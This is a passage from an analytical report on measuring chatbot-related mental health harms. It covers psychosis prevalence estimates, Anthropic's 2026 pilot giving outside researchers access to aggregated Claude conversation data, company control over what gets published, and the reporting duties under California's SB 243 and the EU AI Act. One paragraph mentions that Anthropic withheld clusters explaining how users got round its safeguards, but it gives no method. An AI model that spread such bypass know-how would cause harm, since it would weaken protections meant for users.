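Bergson and colleagues make this mistake themselves when they write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. OpenAI's estimate covers anyone who showed signs during the week, including people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The Vanderbilt study counted a patient only if they had a diagnosis, a clinician had written down their chatbot use, and the researchers judged that the chatbot had made things worse.

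Nobody knows whether any of the Vanderbilt patients were among the users OpenAI flagged, or would have been, so it is meaningless to divide 0.013% by 0.07% and conclude that about a fifth of users with signs of psychosis end up in treatment. The Vanderbilt rate also depends heavily on the denominator. If one in 20 of Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder, the same 28 cases would be 0.26% of the patients with such a disorder, 20 times the published rate.

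The figures can be properly linked only if the same people are in both datasets. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients and include their chat logs. If 200 patients in a first episode agreed to share their logs, researchers could run a company's classifier on the logs and estimate its recall to within about seven percentage points. This would test the classifier against a doctor's diagnosis, which is a better standard than another model's output.

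Until then, comparing trends is more useful than comparing levels. Suppose OpenAI reported that the share of users with signs of psychosis had halved after a new release, while hospitals that ask every patient about chatbots saw no fall in cases. The two sources would still measure different things, but the disagreement would be a good reason to check the classifier.

### Outside researchers and Claude's logs

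In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let outside groups use its data to study their own questions (Anthropic, 2026). Groups at Stanford, at Oxford and at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups wrote the facets and Anthropic ran Clio. The groups then received cluster descriptions and totals, but did not see any conversations.

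The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people delegated work with real consequences. Oxford studied how users seemed to feel, and found that they tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm and to push back in those where it refused. METR estimated how much time coding agents save. When Anthropic described the pilot in August, Oxford and METR were still writing up their results.

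Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the researchers' work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups may publish findings that embarrass Anthropic. It requested some corrections to how the drafts described Clio's methods, but says the conclusions are the researchers' own.

Anthropic's staff also read every cluster before passing it on, and altered or removed a few:

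| Group | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The affected clusters were larger than average, more than twice as large in Stanford's case. Anthropic says it shared most clusters describing misuse and held back only those that explained how people had got round its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. The Oxford row leaves out the facet that Anthropic withheld in full because its wording was suspect.

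That episode points to a weakness in the arrangement, which gave outside groups only one attempt at the real data. Anthropic's staff refine a question over several weeks, looking at results from real conversations as they go. Outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat, where they could check answers against the text, but they couldn't reword questions that worked there and then gave misleading results on Claude's conversations.

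Outsiders also had little chance of noticing if a category they received was misleading. METR's study, which relied on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI, partly addressed this problem by comparing such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers. The two were correlated. Researchers who want to measure delusion or emotional reliance have no equivalent set of right answers, although donated transcripts could provide one.

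The pilot also excluded some evidence that an early warning would need. It covered only consumer accounts, and METR's study included only people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Each study drew its own random sample, so nobody could follow a user from one month to the next. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting research over time. None of the three groups set out to count users who were coming to harm.

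Imperial College London's privacy audit identified no users, which removes one reason for refusing access to more researchers. But Anthropic found the pilot slow and labour-intensive, which is still an obstacle, and has not decided how far it can expand the pilot.

### Who decides whether a worrying figure comes out

OpenAI alone decided what to count in its October 2025 estimates and whether to publish them. Anthropic had the same control over its study of disempowerment. Both companies chose to release unflattering numbers, but the public can't know what other numbers they have.

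In the pilot, outside researchers drew their own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled nearly every earlier step. It chose the three research groups, partly because it already had relationships with them, and its legal and privacy teams had to approve each study design. Its Societal Impacts team had the final say on which data to share. Anthropic says that it did not steer designs towards flattering results, and under its privacy rules an embarrassing finding about how people use Claude is not a reason to withhold data. These commitments are sensible, but a company that wanted to avoid a damaging question could decline the next proposal, and nobody outside would learn what the answer would have been.

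Four of the eleven authors of the trial with MIT worked at OpenAI, but the researchers registered their main questions publicly before they began, so OpenAI could not have quietly dropped the four outcomes if the results had been bad. Companies could do the same with monitoring by announcing in advance that they will publish a particular measure every quarter, whichever way it moves.

A company cannot veto a study of donated transcripts or hospital records. These studies can still have ties to the industry. Moore and colleagues disclose that they received a gift and computing credits from OpenAI. Privacy rules also limit what hospitals can reveal. The Danish team could not give exact numbers for any category with fewer than five patients, much as Clio hides its small clusters.

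Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities, and to publish safety results whatever they show. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief by some of the same researchers, recommends that lawmakers require reports on safety protocols and give external auditors access to models. Auditors with that access could test how a model responds to a person in crisis, but they would need conversation logs to learn how often such conversations happen.

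### What the law requires

California has passed a reporting law for companion chatbots, SB 243. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the law's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions, with several exemptions. Whether ChatGPT fits this definition is debatable. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, such as Replika, but many people use ChatGPT as a companion.

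From 1 July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report once a year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The reports must not identify users. Under the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, the office must post data from the reports online, so operators cannot withhold the number of referrals from the public.

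The number of referrals to crisis lines is a poor measure of harm. Suppose 1,000 users express suicidal thoughts one year and the chatbot refers 900 of them to a crisis line. The next year 2,000 users do so, but the chatbot has become worse at recognising them and refers only 800. The published figure falls by 11% while the number of users expressing suicidal thoughts doubles. A safe chatbot could also have a high figure if it offered a hotline to everyone who mentioned a bad day.

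According to another California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to submit to regular independent audits. The count of detections would have depended on each company's classifier, but auditors might have been able to check it. The later version dropped both counts and the audits. Neither version required companies to report signs of delusion or emotional reliance.

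Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, companies should send a first report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, and within 15 days if it was involved in serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

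These deadlines are far shorter than California's annual cycle, and they might have made OpenAI's support staff treat messages like Brooks's differently. But the duty begins with a known case of harm that someone can trace to the model, and a rise in prevalence doesn't identify such a case. If the share of ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis doubled next month, OpenAI would probably have no clear duty under either law to publish the figure.
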